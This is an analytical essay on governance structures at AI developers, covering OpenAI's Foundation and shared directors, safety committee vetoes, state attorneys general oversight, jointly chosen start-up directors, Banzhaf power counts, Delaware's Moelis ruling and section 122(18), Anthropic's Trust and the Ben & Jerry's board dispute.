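Kolter and Christiano can't remove anyone by themselves. If the company's directors are united, or even split six to three, the Foundation can't use its power to replace them unless some of them change their minds. The table assumes that directors vote on their own removal. A court might expect them to abstain, but then very few people would be left to decide.

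The two Foundation-only directors can change the outcome in one unusual case, when the company's board splits five to four. If both side with the four, they can win a removal vote at the Foundation six to five. Before Christiano joined, Kolter could only have brought the same four directors to a five-to-five tie, and the removal would have failed.

None of Anthropic's trustees sits on the company's board, so trustees who vote to replace a director aren't voting on their own seats. Because they aren't on the board, they also know less about daily business and have to rely on the company for much of their information.

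No outside group elects the Foundation's directors either. A nonprofit has no stockholders, and the Foundation's board chooses its own members, much as Anthropic's trustees do. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the company's directors have most of the votes on who joins the body that appoints them.

### The case for shared directors

OpenAI says the overlap is meant to keep its mission and commercial success moving together and "to avoid fragmented governance". Two separate boards could adopt conflicting policies. If the Foundation's board wanted to withhold a model that the company's board had promised to customers, staff might not know whose instructions to follow. If the same people sat on both boards, they would probably settle the disagreement before staff received conflicting instructions.

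Directors who sit on both boards also know the company well, because they see its budgets, question its executives and learn about problems early. A separate board that met a few times a year could easily miss a warning, or misjudge a director whose work it had never seen.

An observer can learn most of the same things, which weakens this second argument. Kolter, who has no vote at the company, has the right to attend every meeting of its board and committees, and he receives all the information its directors regularly get. OpenAI could give the same rights to more of the Foundation's directors if information were the main concern.

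The argument about conflicting policies is harder to answer. Disagreement between two boards causes problems, especially in an emergency. But an overseer that can never disagree with the company isn't much use, and having a useful one means accepting some friction.

### The case against

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the nonprofit's control "illusory". He argued that there was no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). That was a strong claim, given that the nonprofit's board had dismissed Altman in November 2023, although he soon returned. It has since become harder to defend, because Kolter testified in 2026 that the Foundation's safety committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model.

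Not For Private Gain objects that the power to hire and fire the company's directors would be valuable to people loyal only to the mission, but most of the Foundation's directors also owe duties to the company. The two sets of duties agree on safety questions. On other questions, these directors must serve the mission in their Foundation role but also weigh stockholders' returns in their company role.

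If the company proposed lobbying against a new AI law, the nine people on both boards could properly consider, as company directors, how much the law would cost stockholders. As Foundation directors, they would have to ask whether the lobbying served humanity and whether to replace the people who had approved it. It's hard to believe that many people would approve the lobbying in one role and then condemn themselves for it in the other.

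If the shared directors are mainly loyal to the company, the Foundation's special stock serves instead to protect them from large stockholders such as Microsoft, much as supervoting stock protects a founder. Not For Private Gain cites a *Financial Times* report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Elon Musk. Such a defence can protect a mission as well as the people in charge, so the report doesn't show which purpose mattered more.

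The backgrounds of the newest shared directors have also drawn criticism. Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that Vélez and Vince both run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to feature them on its website. Most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, with no relationship that could compromise their judgement, but the company's board decides who meets that test.

### A second Foundation-only director

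The attorneys general accepted most of the overlap but required at least two Foundation directors to be off the company's board within a year of the recapitalisation. Kolter, the chair of the safety committee, met this condition from the start. OpenAI had until 28 October 2026 to have a second such director.

In September 2026, ten months after the recapitalisation, Not For Private Gain still criticised OpenAI for having no second Foundation-only director. Axios dates Christiano's appointment to 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline for filling the seat.

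His appointment meets Delaware's condition, which only requires two such directors. California's memorandum is less clear. Under it, at least one "current" director of the nonprofit besides Kolter will serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means already a director in October 2025, Christiano doesn't count. OpenAI also suggested a transfer when it promised on its website that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation's board alone. But no existing director is known to have given up a seat at the company.

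The looser reading seems more sensible, because someone who has never been on the company's board is probably more independent of it than a director who has just left. The Foundation linked the appointment to its commitments to the attorneys general but did not claim that it met this one. OpenAI has exactly the minimum, so if either Kolter or Christiano left, it would need a replacement to satisfy the condition.

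### Only the mission on safety questions

The attorneys general also changed what the company's directors may consider. On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's charter replaces the directors' usual duty to balance different interests with a duty to consider only the mission. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests or any other interest.

Suppose a month of extra testing would cost the company $1 billion in sales but might reveal that a new model can help people break into computer networks. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the lost sales against the danger and decide whether to run the tests, but OpenAI's directors have to ignore the loss to stockholders when they decide.

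The rule is strictly worded, but it leaves directors some discretion. The mission is to make sure AGI benefits everyone, and a director might sincerely believe that this requires OpenAI to stay ahead of less careful competitors. That director would then consider money as a means of serving the mission. An outsider would struggle to tell that director from one who simply wanted the sales.

What counts as "safety and security" is also unclear. The term includes everything the Foundation's safety committee decides, but OpenAI hasn't published a fuller definition. Not For Private Gain calls on the company to explain the scope and on the committee to record its reasons for each decision. A regulator could at least check written reasons.

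Directors who sit on both boards must attend yearly training on their separate duties. The company's chief compliance officer gives this training together with outside lawyers. It's a little odd for an officer of the company to teach the Foundation's directors how to stay loyal to the Foundation, though the outside lawyers may help.

### What the attorneys general can do

California's attorney general must receive at least 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to any of these changes:

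- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to the mission in the company's charter
- a charter amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or materially reduces its other Class N rights
- a move of either organisation's headquarters out of California

Delaware's attorney general is entitled to advance notice of significant changes in governance. The notice doesn't count until it contains all the material facts. The attorney general can hire experts to study a proposed change, and the Foundation must pay their reasonable costs.

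Bonta's office gets three weeks' notice of a change but can't veto it. If it objected, it would have to persuade the Foundation to drop the change or go to court, and three weeks is a short time to prepare a case of this size. Unlike most outsiders, though, the attorneys general can enforce the legal duties of a nonprofit's directors, so in principle they could act if the Foundation kept company directors who were undermining the mission. They would have no such power over a public benefit corporation without a nonprofit above it.

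Regular meetings should help the regulators notice problems. Members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. OpenAI Group must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware law requires.

The attorneys general can challenge the people who appoint directors, but no state official can choose a director. An appointment that is merely unwise would also be difficult to challenge in court.

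### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation's strongest power over the company's daily work belongs to its Safety and Security Committee, which can use it without replacing anyone. OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to its full board. The first members were Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman, according to OpenAI (2024), so the chief executive helped oversee the safety of his own company's products. Altman left the committee that September, when OpenAI gave it more independence and made Kolter its chair.

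During the recapitalisation, the attorneys general insisted that the committee stay at the Foundation. The committee oversees safety and security practices across the whole enterprise, including how the company develops and releases models. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt a release, even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee what the California memorandum calls "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This is a reserved veto, a power to block particular actions without controlling the board. If it works as described, the committee can stop the release of a model even if all nine company directors support it.

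The chair must be a Foundation director and may not be a director of the company. Kolter's right to attend the company's meetings is stronger than a typical investor observer's, because the memorandum gives him "full observation rights" and lists no grounds for excluding him. He also receives any AI safety information that the company shares with its own directors.

But the overlap affects the committee too. Kolter and Christiano are the only Foundation directors who don't sit on the company's board, so any other director on the committee must also be a company director. A member who sits on both boards and votes to halt a release may be blocking a plan that the company's board has already discussed and supported.

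The committee's powers also rest partly on a decision the Foundation's board made in September 2024. That board, where shared directors hold nine of the eleven votes, could presumably revise those powers, but it would have to notify California's attorney general before making a material change. The company would also have to keep to its contract with the Foundation unless the two agreed to amend it, and shared directors are a majority of both boards.

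Outsiders can't read the 2024 decision or the contract, so it is hard to judge how broad the approval right is. It is also unclear whether the committee has enough staff, since its members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to give away money. The company must provide the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board has the final word in disputes about this, so the committee may get more help than the public can see.

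### If OpenAI goes public

*OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI was considering a stock market listing in 2027. By September, Not For Private Gain described reports of a listing in 2027 "or sooner". It asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the committee's contract rights would survive a listing.

A stock market listing wouldn't necessarily end either arrangement. The Foundation's Class N stock is already common stock, so it wouldn't have to convert the way investors' preferred stock usually does. Companies often rewrite their charters before a listing, as Anthropic did, but OpenAI Group couldn't take away the Foundation's right to appoint directors without the Foundation's approval and notice to California's attorney general. However, the shared directors dominate the Foundation's board, so the same people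 could propose and approve the change.

If the Foundation kept its right to appoint the board, OpenAI Group would probably qualify as a controlled company under stock exchange rules and so would not need a majority of independent directors under those rules. OpenAI's agreement with California would still require one.

New shares could also make it easier for investors to remove directors by diluting the Foundation's ordinary stock, which counts in the two-thirds vote. If the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to 15%, the other stockholders would need about 78% of their own votes to remove a director over its opposition, compared with 90% on the 2025 figures.

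## Jointly chosen directors as the deciding vote

The OpenAI Foundation can appoint every director of OpenAI Group without anyone else's agreement. In many start-ups, by contrast, founders and investors each choose the same number of directors, and both must agree on the last one. This jointly chosen director has the deciding vote when the two sides disagree.

### Who proposes, who consents and who can remove

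The charter or a voting agreement sets the rules for the seat. According to *Independent Directors and Board Control in Venture Finance* (Broughman, 2008), these documents typically require the founders and investors to approve the director unanimously. Some instead require a majority of the common stockholders and a majority of the preferred stockholders, voting separately. Either way, each side can refuse a candidate.

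A joint vote protects each side less than a rule requiring both to consent. At Larkfield, the invented developer, common and preferred stockholders vote together on seat 5. Anyone with a majority of the combined votes could fill that seat over the other side's objections, unless a contract required the signers to vote for someone both sides had approved.

There are other ways to fill the last seat, and they can produce quite different directors.

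| Method | Who proposes | Who can refuse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual consent | Either side | Either side | The seat may stay empty |
| One side nominates and the other approves | The nominating side | The approving side | The nominating side chooses which candidates the other sees |
| The sitting directors choose | Any director | Enough directors to prevent a majority | A side that already controls the board can fill the seat alone |

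Suppose the founders and investors rate each candidate on a scale from 0 (would always support the founders) to 10 (would always support the investors). The investors would rather leave the seat empty than accept anyone below 4, and the founders feel the same about anyone above 6. If the founders nominate, they can propose a 4 and expect the investors to agree, while if the investors nominate, they can propose a 6. Under mutual consent, the result could be anywhere from 4 to 6, depending on who bargains better.

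If the sitting directors choose the deciding director by majority vote, and the founders and investors have two directors each, neither side can make the choice alone. But if the founders have three directors and the investors have two, the founders can choose the deciding director without the investors' agreement.

If the two sides can't agree on a director, the seat stays empty and the remaining directors can split evenly, with nobody to break the tie. If a jointly chosen director already holds the seat, Delaware's default rule keeps that person there until the stockholders elect a successor, so a side that likes the current director can refuse every replacement. The contract can prevent this by naming an outsider to choose the director if the two sides don't agree by a deadline. As a last resort, Delaware's Court of Chancery can appoint a custodian if a deadlock threatens irreparable harm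 to the company.

Removal needs the same protection as appointment. If common and preferred stockholders elect the director together, the default rule lets a majority of their combined votes remove the director too. A side that holds that majority could then agree to a director and remove them just before a close vote. A contract can require both sides to agree to a removal, but a director who turns out to be biased will then keep the seat for as long as the favoured side wants.

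### Counting coalitions with the Banzhaf index

The Banzhaf index measures how often a bloc of voters can change a result. A winning coalition is any combination of blocs with enough votes to win, and a bloc is critical to it if the coalition would lose without that bloc. A bloc's share of the power is the number of winning coalitions to which it is critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all blocs.

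The calculation assumes that every director attends and has one vote, and that the directors in each bloc always vote together. It also treats every coalition as equally likely.

Take a five-seat board with two founder directors, two investor directors and one jointly chosen director. A motion needs three votes, so no bloc can win alone. These are the winning coalitions:

| Coalition | Votes | Critical blocs |
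|---|---|---|
| Founders and investors | 4 | Both |
| Founders and joint director | 3 | Both |
| Investors and joint director | 3 | Both |
| All three blocs | 5 | None |

Each of the three blocs is critical twice, so each has one third of the power. The jointly chosen director therefore has as much power as the two founders voting together or the two investors voting together.

Suppose a seven-seat board has three directors chosen by a mission trust, two by the founders, one by the investors, and one jointly. A motion needs four votes to pass.

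| Coalition | Votes | Critical blocs |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and founders | 5 | Both |
| Trust and investor | 4 | Both |
| Trust and joint director | 4 | Both |
| Trust, founders and investor | 6 | Trust |
| Trust, founders and joint director | 6 | Trust |
| Trust, investor and joint director | 5 | Trust |
| Founders, investor and joint director | 4 | All three |
| All four blocs | 7 | None |

The trust is critical six times out of twelve, which gives it half the power. Each of the others is critical twice and has one sixth of the power. The founders' second seat adds nothing to their power on this measure, because their two votes are critical no more often than the investor's single vote.

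If the trust gained a fourth seat, it would have all the power, because its four directors could win a vote on their own and nobody could win without them. A majority is therefore worth much more than a large minority, and the jointly chosen director matters only on a board where nobody has a majority.

The index is a fairly crude guide to influence, because real coalitions aren't equally likely. On the five-seat board, the jointly chosen director decides every dispute between the founders and investors but can't affect anything they agree on. If both sides wanted to release an AI model early and the director thought it unsafe, the director would lose four to one.

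### Why both sides might prefer a compromise

Broughman, a legal scholar, built a mathematical model to explain why founders and investors would give an outsider so much power. In the model, the investor cares only about money, while the founder also cares about private benefits such as being in charge. They can't write a contract covering every future decision, so whoever controls the board can later use that control against the other's interests.

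Suppose the investor wants to sell the company today and the founder wants to wait a year. Each proposes a date, and the jointly chosen director must pick one of the two. If both know that the director prefers a sale in six months, both have reason to propose that date, because the director would pick whichever proposal was closer to it. If either side had controlled the board, it would have chosen its own preferred date instead.

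The two sides' proposals don't fully converge if they are unsure what the director wants. In Broughman's example, the director's favourite is equally likely to be any option between the two extremes. On the same one-year scale, the investor would propose three months and the founder nine. Each would win half the time, and both would do slightly worse on average than if they had agreed on six. But even the losing side would get something less extreme than its opponent's first choice.

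Broughman also found that a bad decision is more likely to stand when the director leans towards the investor than when the director leans towards the founder. The investor can pay the founder to accept a better plan, but the founder may not have enough money to pay the investor.

The model predicts that founders will keep control when they need little money, share it when they need more, and give it up when investors won't otherwise invest. It assumes that the directors each side appoints vote for that side's interests, which they aren't legally supposed to do. It also leaves out the public. The founder and investor may reach an efficient compromise on a sale date, but their bargaining gives neither a reason to care about harm to people outside the company.

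*The Role of Independent Directors in Startup Firms* (Broughman 2010) describes these directors as arbitrators of disputes between the two sides, whereas outside directors of public companies mainly monitor management. The Silicon Valley start-ups in its data used several methods to find someone unbiased. The article also warns that stricter legal duties could undermine the role, presumably because a director who must always put one group's interests first has less room to arbitrate. In the later Trados opinion, Laster told directors to maximise value for the residual claimants, which makes that concern more serious.

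### What happened on start-up boards

*Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025) provides the best evidence on how common these arrangements are. It traces the boards of 7,780 US start-ups backed by venture capital between 2002 and 2017, using a commercial database and the notices that companies file with the US securities regulator when they sell stock privately. It sorts the directors into executives, investors and independents.

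After the second round of funding, the median board had two executives, two investors and one independent director, the same as in the five-seat example. Control usually passed from founders to this kind of shared control, and then to investors. Executives controlled nearly half of the boards after the first round, and investors controlled 62% by the fourth. When founders lost control between one year of funding and the next, the board moved to shared control 71% of the time. When shared control ended, investors took over 85% of the time.

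An independent director may not have been jointly chosen. Ewens and Malenko counted directors as independent if they had no affiliation with an investor and were not founders or employees, regardless of who chose them. Broughman's account of the contracts suggests that mutual approval was normal, but Ewens and Malenko's larger study doesn't show how often it happened.

Some of the findings fit the idea that independent directors act as mediators. Companies were more likely to give an independent director the deciding vote if their first investors included one with a record of replacing chief executives. The difference was modest, at 3.4 percentage points from a base of about 18%. Independent directors were less likely to have that role when the investor had backed the same founder or chief executive before, perhaps because the two already trusted each other. These are correlations, and investors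 who often replace chief executives may choose companies that are unusual in other ways.

The deciding vote can also be worth money. *Renegotiation of Cash Flow Rights in the Sale of VC-Backed Firms* (Broughman and Fried, 2010) studied 50 Silicon Valley companies sold in 2003 and 2004 for an average of $55 million. A sale needs approval from a majority of directors, so investors without a board majority had to win over at least one director outside their group.

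In 11 of the 50 sales, investors gave up part of what their contracts owed them, an average of $3.7 million, so that common stockholders would get more. Other things being equal, the expected concession was about $1.5 million larger when investors lacked a board majority. The director they had to persuade could have been a founder rather than a jointly chosen outsider, so the study measures the value of blocking investors in general.

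Founders' bargaining position has improved since then. After the second funding round, investors controlled 60% of the boards of start-ups that raised their first round in 2003, but about 25% of the boards of those that did so in 2013. Ewens and Malenko link this partly to a larger supply of capital, which let founders demand better terms. They also found that investors became less likely to control the boards of internet companies after Amazon's cloud service, launched in 2006, reduced the money those companies needed at the start.

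AI developers are a difficult case for this theory. They need enormous amounts of money, which should give investors more control, yet the founders of Anthropic and SpaceX kept control of the general vote. The most likely explanation is that investors competed so hard to buy the stock that they had little power to demand board seats. The sample can't be used to test this explanation because it ended before today's leading AI developers had raised most of their money.

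### Whether the deciding director leans towards investors

A venture investor may sit on many boards and can recommend a helpful director for another board, while a founder usually has only one company. A director who hopes for future appointments therefore has more reason to please the investor, even if both sides approved the appointment.

When independent directors have past professional connections to others on the board, nearly all are to investors. Ewens and Malenko looked for earlier shared investments, board service or jobs in venture capital. About 20% of independent directors had such a connection to an investor or executive on the board after the first funding round, rising to 30% by the fourth. Only 1% had one to the entrepreneurs. When the researchers counted connected directors as members of the side they knew, roughly 10% to 13% of the companies with shared control became investor-controlled,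 and 1% to 3% became founder-controlled.

There is less evidence that the prospect of future board seats influences these directors. Independent directors in the sample held an average of 1.16 independent seats over their careers, and at least three quarters held one. If investors rewarded loyal directors with new seats, they rarely did so. Companies also usually pay independent directors in common stock, which aligns their financial interests more closely with the founders' than with the preferred stockholders'. Directors who joined before investors took control were less likely than later ones to have connections to either side.

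But a small chance of a reward can still affect someone's behaviour, and a board seat isn't the only possible reward. An investor could fund a director's next company, and a founder could offer a job, as Anthropic did when it hired Cuéllar from its own Trust. Most jointly chosen directors are probably not secretly investors' directors, but a founder should check a candidate's past ties before agreeing, which are also easier to check than hopes of a future reward.

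### OpenAI's three-person board

OpenAI is the best-known AI developer to have had jointly chosen directors, although they were part of an emergency settlement. Four days after the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, OpenAI announced that he would return as chief executive under a new initial board. Its members were Bret Taylor (chair), Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo.

D'Angelo had been on the board that dismissed Altman, and Taylor and Summers were new. Altman had no seat at first, and neither did Greg Brockman, a co-founder who had chaired the previous board and left in protest.

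Under the nonprofit's rules, only its existing directors could choose new ones, so Altman had no formal right to approve anyone. But the outgoing directors wanted a settlement that would bring him back, and he could refuse to return under a board he didn't trust, so in practice both sides had to accept the three names.

On an ordinary five-seat board, the jointly chosen director needs the support of one side to win a vote. At OpenAI, the settlement gave the newcomers, Taylor and Summers, two of the three seats, and so control of the board rather than just a casting vote. Together they could outvote D'Angelo, and as a bloc they would have had all the power on the Banzhaf index. D'Angelo could decide a vote only if they disagreed.

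The joint selection also covered only one set of appointments. OpenAI announced no rule that later directors would need the consent of both sides. The three sitting directors could add anyone, and in March 2024 they added four people: Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo. Altman was back on the board within four months, and D'Angelo was the only director left from the group that had dismissed him.

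Taylor and Summers may not have favoured Altman from the start. They brought him back to the board after an outside law firm had reviewed his dismissal, and may have thought the evidence supported him. But a board that both sides accept as balanced can quickly lose that balance if the first directors are free to choose the rest. A contract could have required both sides' consent for every new director over, say, the next two years.

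### No known joint seat at today's leading developers

No leading AI developer is publicly known to have a true jointly chosen seat. At Anthropic, OpenAI Group and SpaceX, one party or one stockholder vote fills each seat without needing anyone else's approval. At Google's parent company, Alphabet, and at Meta, stockholders elect all the directors in one general vote, and the founders have extra votes.

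Smaller private developers may have jointly chosen directors under voting agreements they haven't published. Such a director would make little difference at Thinking Machines if the reports are right that Mira Murati can outvote all the other directors.

A director can have the deciding vote without being jointly chosen. Yasmin Razavi, whom only the preferred stockholders had chosen, probably had it at Anthropic in October 2026. The Trust had only three directors on the board that month, and Dario Amodei could break ties. If the Trust's directors voted as one bloc and the two Amodeis as another, with Razavi as the third, any two blocs could win a vote but none could win alone. Razavi would therefore have had one third of the power, the same as the Trust's three directors combined.

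The listing weakened her position because she now needs the founders' votes to keep her seat. She will also have no power on this measure once the Trust has four directors who vote together.

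## A board majority compared with a list of vetoes

The Banzhaf index counts only votes at board meetings, but some actions also need the consent of someone outside the board. An investor who elects no directors can still block the sale of a company if the investor's stock carries a veto over it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who can say no when commercial pressure conflicts with Anthropic's mission. A mission body could get that power by electing most of the directors, holding vetoes, or both.

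A board majority can initiate actions that nobody listed in advance. Four of seven directors can dismiss the chief executive, adopt a testing policy or cancel a product. But the body that elected them has only indirect power. Its directors owe duties to the company and have their own opinions, so a trustee who wants a model withdrawn has to persuade them.

The holder of a reserved veto doesn't have to persuade anyone. If a charter says the company may not hand over a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without a trust's consent, the trust can block a transfer by refusing. But the trust can't use its veto to propose anything, and it can block only the actions the drafters listed. A veto over public releases, for example, might not cover a model that the company uses only internally.

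### What preferred stockholders can block

Investors have long used vetoes, which they call protective provisions. Under a typical list, based on the NVCA's model charter, the company needs the preferred stockholders' consent to:

- sell, merge or dissolve the company
- amend the charter or bylaws, in some versions only if the change harms the preferred stock
- create stock that ranks equal to or ahead of theirs
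- pay dividends or buy back common stock
- borrow more than an agreed amount
- change the number of directors

The parties negotiate what share of the preferred stock must consent. Larkfield, the invented developer, has 40 million preferred shares and 60 million common shares. If its charter required consent from 60% of the preferred stock, or 24 million shares, investors with just over 16 million preferred shares could block a sale that everyone else wanted, even though they would own about 16% of the company.

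Contracts sometimes give a veto to the investors' director instead. The NVCA's model investors' rights agreement has an optional list of actions that need that director's approval, which can include dismissing senior executives, entering a new line of business and licensing out important technology. A director has to use this power for the company's benefit, while a stockholder who doesn't control the company can generally vote in their own interest. A veto over dismissals makes a mission majority much less valuable, because its directors can't replace the chief executive without the investors' director's approval.

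Nothing on the standard list of vetoes mentions safety, but investors can still use these vetoes to put pressure on directors who want to be careful. Suppose Larkfield's trust elected three of the five directors, and those three voted to withdraw the company's main product for a year. They wouldn't need the investors' consent, but the company would lose most of its revenue and have to raise money, probably from new investors who insisted on being paid first if it failed. The existing preferred stockholders could refuse to allow the new stock until the product was back on sale. They could also block a large loan or a merger with a more cautious developer.

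That threat is limited because the investors would lose much of their own investment if Larkfield ran out of money, so they might give in before the directors did. The same vetoes can also help a mission body. A rule that investors must approve any change in the size of the board makes it harder for someone else to add seats and outnumber the trust's directors.

A mission majority has less need for its own veto over a sale if the company is a public benefit corporation. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the price.

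Protective provisions normally end when preferred stock converts at a public offering, as Anthropic's did in November 2026. Anthropic's founders now have a similar veto over questions that go to a general stockholder vote, because nothing can pass there without their 50.1%. OpenAI Group is still private and has preferred stock, so its investors may have protective provisions.

### Moelis and section 122(18)

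A veto can also come from a contract. It was unclear how much of a board's authority a Delaware company could sign away in a contract until 2024, when a dispute unrelated to AI forced an answer.

The investment bank Moelis & Company went public in 2014. It signed an agreement requiring its board to get approval from its founder, Ken Moelis, for 18 categories of action, which covered most of what a board does. According to Akin Gump's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery in Moelis Stockholder-Agreement Dispute*, the company disclosed the agreement in its prospectus, and Ken Moelis also had voting control through supervoting stock. A pension fund that had held shares since 2014 sued in March 2023.

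In February 2024 Laster, who had also decided the Trados case, held that the approval rights were void. Under section 141(a), only the statute or the charter can limit the board's power to manage the company, and these rights were in neither. Laster treated a lender's say over new debt as an ordinary commercial term, but the Moelis agreement as a way of governing the company. He accepted that the company could have achieved most of the same result by putting the rights in its charter.

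Delaware's legislature changed the law within months. Section 122(18), in force since August 2024, lets a company promise a current or prospective stockholder that it won't take certain actions, or won't take them without a named person's consent. The company must receive something in return, and the contract can't conflict with the charter or include anything that would be unlawful in a charter. Other stockholders don't vote on the contract.

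Dozens of law professors opposed the change, mainly because a board could now give away much of its authority by contract without asking stockholders. Supporters replied that investors had relied on such agreements for years and needed to know they were valid. Directors still owe their usual duties when they sign one, so a stockholder can challenge the decision to sign even if the law permits that kind of contract.

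The Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's ruling on 20 January 2026, but only because the pension fund had sued too late. A void contract term has no effect even if nobody challenges it, while a voidable one stands unless someone challenges it in time. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026) explain that the court decided which kind this was by asking whether the company had any lawful way to achieve the same thing. It did, so the founder's rights were at most voidable. The usual time limit for suing was three years, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Controversial Moelis Decision*, and the fund had waited about nine.

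The court didn't decide whether the founder's rights were valid, as Debevoise points out in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026), and it avoided ruling on the new statute. In *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026), Cooley expects the decision to make similar challenges harder in practice.

Contractual vetoes are therefore safer for a mission body that owns stock than for one that doesn't. Section 122(18) seems to allow the kind of contract that gives the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee its veto. A safety charity with no shares couldn't use the section unless it planned to acquire some. Contracts are also easier to hide than charters, and the parties can often amend them without telling anybody.

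### Five tests

| Task | Majority of directors | List of vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| Start a pause | Can order one | Usually can't |
| Stop a release | Can, if enough directors agree in time | Can, if the list covers it |
| Replace management | Can dismiss the chief executive | Can at most block a dismissal or an appointment |
| Survive a new financing | Yes, if a class of stock elects the seats | Yes, if the charter or a lasting contract protects the vetoes |
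| Act on poor information | Directors can demand records but must first suspect a problem | The holder can refuse until the company explains itself |

A veto over releases can't stop a training run already under way. Making permission expire partly solves this. If a developer needed fresh consent every six months to keep training its largest model, a trust could pause the training by withholding consent. The trust still couldn't tell staff what to do during the pause, such as which tests to run.

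Vetoes are better than a board majority at stopping a release at short notice. If a company plans to launch a model on Friday, a board majority needs a meeting, a quorum and enough votes, while a veto holder needs to send one letter. But a veto over releases depends on how "release" is defined. A company could give the model to 50 large customers and call it a trial, or describe a much more capable system as an update. A board majority can stop either without having to show that it counts as a release.

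A board majority differs most from a list of vetoes when the executives themselves are the problem, because a majority can replace the chief executive. A veto holder can reject one reckless plan after another, but the same chief executive will prepare the next one and decide how to describe it.

Issuing new stock doesn't dilute the right to elect a board majority or a list of vetoes if the charter protects them properly. Both are at risk when a developer urgently needs money and a new investor asks the mission body to give up some of its rights. A veto over new stock is very useful then, because the company can't take the money without the holder's agreement. A board majority elected by the mission body can also reject the investor's terms, but those directors are responsible for keeping the company solvent. If the alternative is missing a payment to a cloud provider, they may well accept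 terms that weaken the body that elected them.

Directors seem to have better access to information than veto holders, since Delaware law lets them inspect company records for purposes related to their role. A veto holder may know only what the company has agreed to share. But the company must ask for the veto holder's consent, so even a poorly informed veto holder can withhold it until the test results arrive. Directors who have left product launches to the chief executive may learn of a dangerous one only afterwards. However, the company can also win a veto holder's consent with a misleading summary, which the veto holder will struggle to detect without other sources of information.

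### What advance notice is worth

Besides electing most of the board, Anthropic's Trust has a right to advance notice of some major actions. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* calls these notice rights "protective provisions", the term investors use for their vetoes, but the Trust can't block an action by withholding consent under them.

According to Morley and colleagues, the rights cover key board actions that may materially affect the company's business or organisation. The charter in force in early October 2026 had more specific triggers, and loops gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. Neither seems to cover an ordinary product launch, so the trustees may have no right to hear about a new model before the public does.

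Suppose Anthropic's board planned to give another company the weights of its best model, and all seven seats were full. Once the trustees had notice, they could ask their four directors to vote against the transfer. If one of the four supported it, the trustees could try to replace that director before the vote. That might be possible with a month's notice, but with two days' notice they would probably not find a candidate, let alone check whether the person was suitable.

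The directors the Trust elects would normally hear about such a plan, but they might feel bound to keep the board's discussions confidential. With a formal right to notice, the trustees don't have to rely on a director to tell them. The trustees can also object informally, since Anthropic describes advising the board and the company's leaders as part of the Trust's job.

Anthropic's registration statement describes no general veto for the Trust. The only clear exception is that, under the October charter, nobody could convert the Trust's own stock into ordinary stock without the Trust's consent. Four days before the statement was published, the summary of Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German-language version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, said that the Trust can stop company decisions. This was probably shorthand for what the Trust's directors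 can do.

Notice is therefore of little use unless the Trust has enough directors in place to act on it. When a seat is empty, as one was in October 2026, the trustees could learn about a transfer in time and still lack the votes to stop it. A consent right over the transfer of powerful models would protect the mission better in that situation, but it would require the trustees to judge a technical question themselves, possibly with little help.

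### Ben & Jerry's

The longest-running test of reserved powers without control is at Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. Its founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, sold it to Unilever, a consumer goods company, in 2000 for a reported $326 million. Unilever promised to keep an independent board responsible for the brand's social mission and integrity. Unilever controlled the finances and operations, and could appoint the chief executive after consulting the board.

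The independent directors held a majority of the seats on the Ben & Jerry's board, but the sale agreement limited what they could decide. They couldn't control the budget or choose the chief executive, and their position depended on the owner keeping its promises.

This worked fairly well for about 20 years. Then in 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever responded in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling the ice cream there. The independent board sued, but a judge refused to block the deal, and the two sides settled that December. The board believed it had authority over the decision, but it couldn't enforce that authority before Unilever completed the sale.

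The board sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of silencing its statements about Gaza. It later alleged that Unilever had removed the chief executive without the consultation the agreement required. In December 2025, Unilever moved its ice cream business into a separate company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Unilever kept 19.9% of Magnum, Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*.

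Magic Baltimore's *Ben & Jerry's sold for $326 million with 1 condition* reports that Magnum had removed the independent directors by 1 January 2026. Magnum says it acted within its contractual rights. In its view, the directors became ineligible rather than being dismissed, some because they had exceeded term limits and others because of alleged misconduct. The directors call the removals a coordinated dismantling of the board.

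The charity funded by Ben & Jerry's joined the lawsuit in March 2026, after Magnum stopped paying it. Magnum told Marrow that it was committed to funding the charity and that its changes to the board were standard corporate governance.

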